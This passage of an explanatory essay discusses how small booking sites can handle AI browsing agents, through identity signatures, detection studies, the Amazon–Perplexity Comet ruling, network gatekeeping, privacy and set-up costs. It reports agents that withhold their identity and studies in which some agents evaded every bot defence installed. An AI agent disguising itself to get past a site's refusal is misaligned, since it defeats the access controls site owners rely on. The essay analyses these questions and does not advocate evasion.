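Some of those sites may have been right to be suspicious, because the program was pretending to be ChatGPT's. The researchers therefore had a genuine Anthropic fetcher request 326 pages from one of Anthropic's published network addresses. It received 77% of the pages that sites had denied to the researchers' imitation. This is good evidence that proof of identity helps, but it doesn't directly test signatures, because sites could verify this fetcher by its address.

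An operator who cares only about getting the page is better off declaring its agent when *r*, the chance that a site refuses a declared agent, is less than *d*, the chance that it detects and refuses an undeclared one. With a name alone, *r* is about 21%. If proof of identity reversed 77% of those refusals, *r* would fall to about 5%. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria tested Cloudflare's detection on seven AI browsing agents, and it caught one. If *d* is therefore about 14%, declaring improves the agent's chance of getting the page only when it can prove its identity.

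This calculation is rough because one product's result on seven agents does not establish a rate for all sites, and the refusal figures come from different agents. The cloaking study also left out login and shopping-cart pages, which resemble a studio's booking page more than a home page does. But a booking vendor can influence how both declared and undeclared agents fare. For example, it could alert declared agents when a place opens, so that their users benefit from declaring them. If it instead shuts declared agents out of the Tuesday rush while undeclared ones get through, members will soon learn to use undeclared agents.

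An altered page may be harder to deal with than a refusal. A refused agent can tell the nurse that it couldn't read the timetable, but if the site sends agents a different price or a promotion, both she and the agent may fail to notice. Chen, Chen and Karray found that content written only for agents was rare.

### Recognising agents that do not declare themselves

A site that wants to refuse undeclared agents has to infer which visitors are agents. Wang and colleagues compared the seven agents with 56 students on a test website, where each visitor booked a flight, shopped and used a forum. Their classifier could distinguish the agents from people, and from one another, mainly by how they behaved on the page. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues tested six agents between January and May 2026 and could also distinguish all of them, by technical traits of their connections and browsers (*On the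 Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, 2026). Attempts to disguise an agent often made it easier to recognise.

Agents are easier to recognise in a study than to keep out in practice. Some of the agents that Fayolle and colleagues tested got past every defence the team installed, including free products that a small site might use. Wang and colleagues warn that future agents may behave more like people, so a vendor would have to keep updating its detector.

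The studio would also lose customers by blocking people it mistook for agents. Suppose members make 900 bookings a month by hand and 100 through agents, and a detector catches 95% of the agent bookings and wrongly flags 2% of those made by hand. It would stop 95 agent bookings and 18 made by hand. Some of those 18 might come from members who use assistive software or have difficulty using a mouse, and a sample of 56 undergraduates is unlikely to represent them well. Asking flagged visitors to confirm by text message would do less harm than refusing their bookings, though a member's agent might be able to read her messages too.

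### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon tried to use the law to exclude the AI assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can shop in a user's Amazon account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the Amazon Store. Perplexity declined to identify the assistant in its user-agent string, the text a browser sends to tell a website what software it is, which would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

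Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025. It accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping on a real person's behalf, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Both accounts of Amazon's motives could be true, because a shop that earns money from adverts has a commercial reason to oppose agents that ignore them, even if it also has real security concerns.

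The main claim was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US federal law against accessing computers without authorisation. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the San Francisco federal district court, granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon", as Courthouse News quotes the order. She relied on *Power Ventures*, an earlier decision against a company that kept using Facebook accounts with their owners' consent after Facebook had told it to stop. By that reasoning, a member's permission would not be enough if the site had refused the agent.

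The injunction never took effect. PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026) reports that the judge delayed it for seven days. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then paused it during the appeal. News/Media Alliance (2026) filed a brief supporting Amazon. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the browser developer Mozilla and others joined, supported Perplexity.

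On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to win its claim. The Act punishes anyone who accesses a computer without authorisation. The court reasoned that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it was the user who accessed Amazon. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the opinion at length.

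This conclusion depended on how Comet works. According to the opinion's description, reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site, but the requests to Amazon come from the user's computer. EFF notes in its account of the ruling that the court credited it with the clearest explanation of this arrangement.

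The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal laws in favour of the accused. They were concerned that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminally liable for using an agent. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason as the federal one, because it also depended on who had accessed the computers or caused the access. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the court as the first federal appeals court to consider how such laws apply to AI agents.

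On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

### What the ruling left open

ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) explains that the court looked at who had accessed Amazon's computers, not at whether Perplexity had authorisation. Because the court decided that Perplexity was not the one accessing them, Amazon's refusal did not matter to this claim. The court did not hold that agents have a right to conceal themselves or that a site must serve them, and Amazon can still try to block the assistant by technical means.

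The panel wrote that its opinion does not "establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The opinion concerns only the likely outcome of the case, and Amazon's claims continue in the district court. According to HaystackID, the panel did not decide whether contract or tort claims could succeed against agent operators in other contexts, and it acknowledged that more autonomous systems could present different facts. One example might be an agent that runs on its developer's computers. Its requests would reach the site from the developer rather than from the user's laptop, so the reasoning about who accessed the site would be harder to apply.

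A footnote preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service for users. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for those users, who could now face claims themselves. He says that if sites can enforce any ban they write into their terms, people could break the law by accident while doing ordinary things online. But he also says that Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and that sites need some power to exclude harmful visitors.

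Goldman also doubts that companies supplying agents are safe under other laws. He cites a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster successfully sued RMG, which, on his reading, supplied ticket-buying software to brokers and helped them use it. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, perhaps Ticketmaster should have sued only the brokers. Or the older case might mean that Amazon can still win on a different theory. Courts may examine how much help each agent company gives its users, which would make outcomes hard to predict and cases expensive to defend.

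A studio is unlikely to sue a member or an AI company over a $10 class. The footnote is the easiest part of the ruling for it to use, because the studio already has a contract with every member. It could require members to use only agents that identify themselves, and suspend booking rights after repeated violations. A US appeals ruling would not decide the matter for a gym in Melbourne, but the gym could put the same condition in its terms. Either business would still have to detect violations, and a member whose agent had caused no trouble might reasonably object to losing her account over a missing signature.

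### Who decides which agents get in

The technical standard lets anyone publish a key, so a valid signature can identify an unknown operator to the studio but can't show whether that operator is trustworthy. Most small sites will let a security network or host decide which operators to trust, which gives a few companies a great deal of influence over which agents can use the web.

Fayolle and colleagues cite an estimate that 22.7% of websites used Cloudflare in May 2026. In the cloaking study, a few intermediaries determined most of the refusals, and sites' robots.txt files disclosed only about one in eight refusals of agents that fetch pages for users. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues report that one large network, by default, turns apparent agents away from any page with adverts on newly added sites. A studio owner could therefore be turning customers' agents away without having decided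 to.

Defenders of these networks can reply that the networks see attacks across millions of sites and respond faster than any gym could. That is a good reason to let them stop a flood of requests, but a weaker reason to let them refuse a single visit from an unfamiliar agent. A network could treat a new operator that signs its requests like an ordinary visitor, with a modest limit on requests, and restrict it further only after bad conduct. This would let a new agent company build a record without first asking permission. It would also encourage persistent offenders to return with new keys, so the limit for newcomers would have to stay low.

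South also raises the concern that companies could each develop their own identity system for agents. A small vendor would then have to support several incompatible schemes or choose which customers' agents to accept. A common standard reduces that risk only if the networks recognise signatures from operators that are not their customers.

### Privacy

The studio learns very little about any one user from the signature of a company with millions of users, because they all share the company's key. But if someone runs an agent at home with her own key, and the agent signs every request, the sites it visits could recognise the key and combine their records about her. This would matter little at the studio, which knows who she is when she logs in, but she might not want a clinic to recognise her while she reads about a medical condition.

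She could avoid most of this by letting the agent read public pages unsigned and sign only when it acts on an account. That works only if sites keep serving unsigned visitors, which is one reason not to require signatures to view a timetable. A delegation token also reveals which AI service a member uses. The vendor needs that information to revoke access if the service is compromised, but does not need to sell it to advertisers.

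Detecting agents, rather than having them declare themselves, also raises privacy problems. Wang and colleagues derived 468 features from each visit to identify agents, 418 from the browser and 50 from the visitor's behaviour. A site that relied on such detection would have to collect data about everyone who opened the page, including members who have never used an agent. A signature and a token for a logged-in booking usually require less information about fewer people.

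### Set-up work for small sites

The studio can't install a signature check in software it doesn't control. Owners often lack even simpler controls. Fayolle and colleagues note that some can't edit robots.txt because their hosting company prevents it. Someone with a home-made site may have full access to the code but not know how to manage keys, expired signatures and revoked tokens.

A booking vendor can do this work once for all its customers. If adding signature checks and delegation tokens took 100 hours at $100 an hour, it would cost a vendor with 500 studios $20 per studio, plus maintenance. The vendor could take much of the design from existing login standards. Hosts could offer similar protection to home-made sites, but a host can verify only who sent a request, so the site's own code has to check which member owns which booking.

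Few owners will change the settings, so the defaults matter a lot. A sensible default would let any visitor, signed or unsigned, read the timetable if it sent requests reasonably slowly. Booking would require the member's ordinary login or a token she had approved, and cancellation with either would be limited to her own bookings. The owner could choose whether to let agents book the busiest classes, and the settings page would show how many bookings agents had made and how many requests the system had refused.

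If the vendor can't afford everything at once, it should add the ownership check first. Signatures and tokens become more useful as more agents support them, so a small vendor can wait to add them until enough of its members' agents do.
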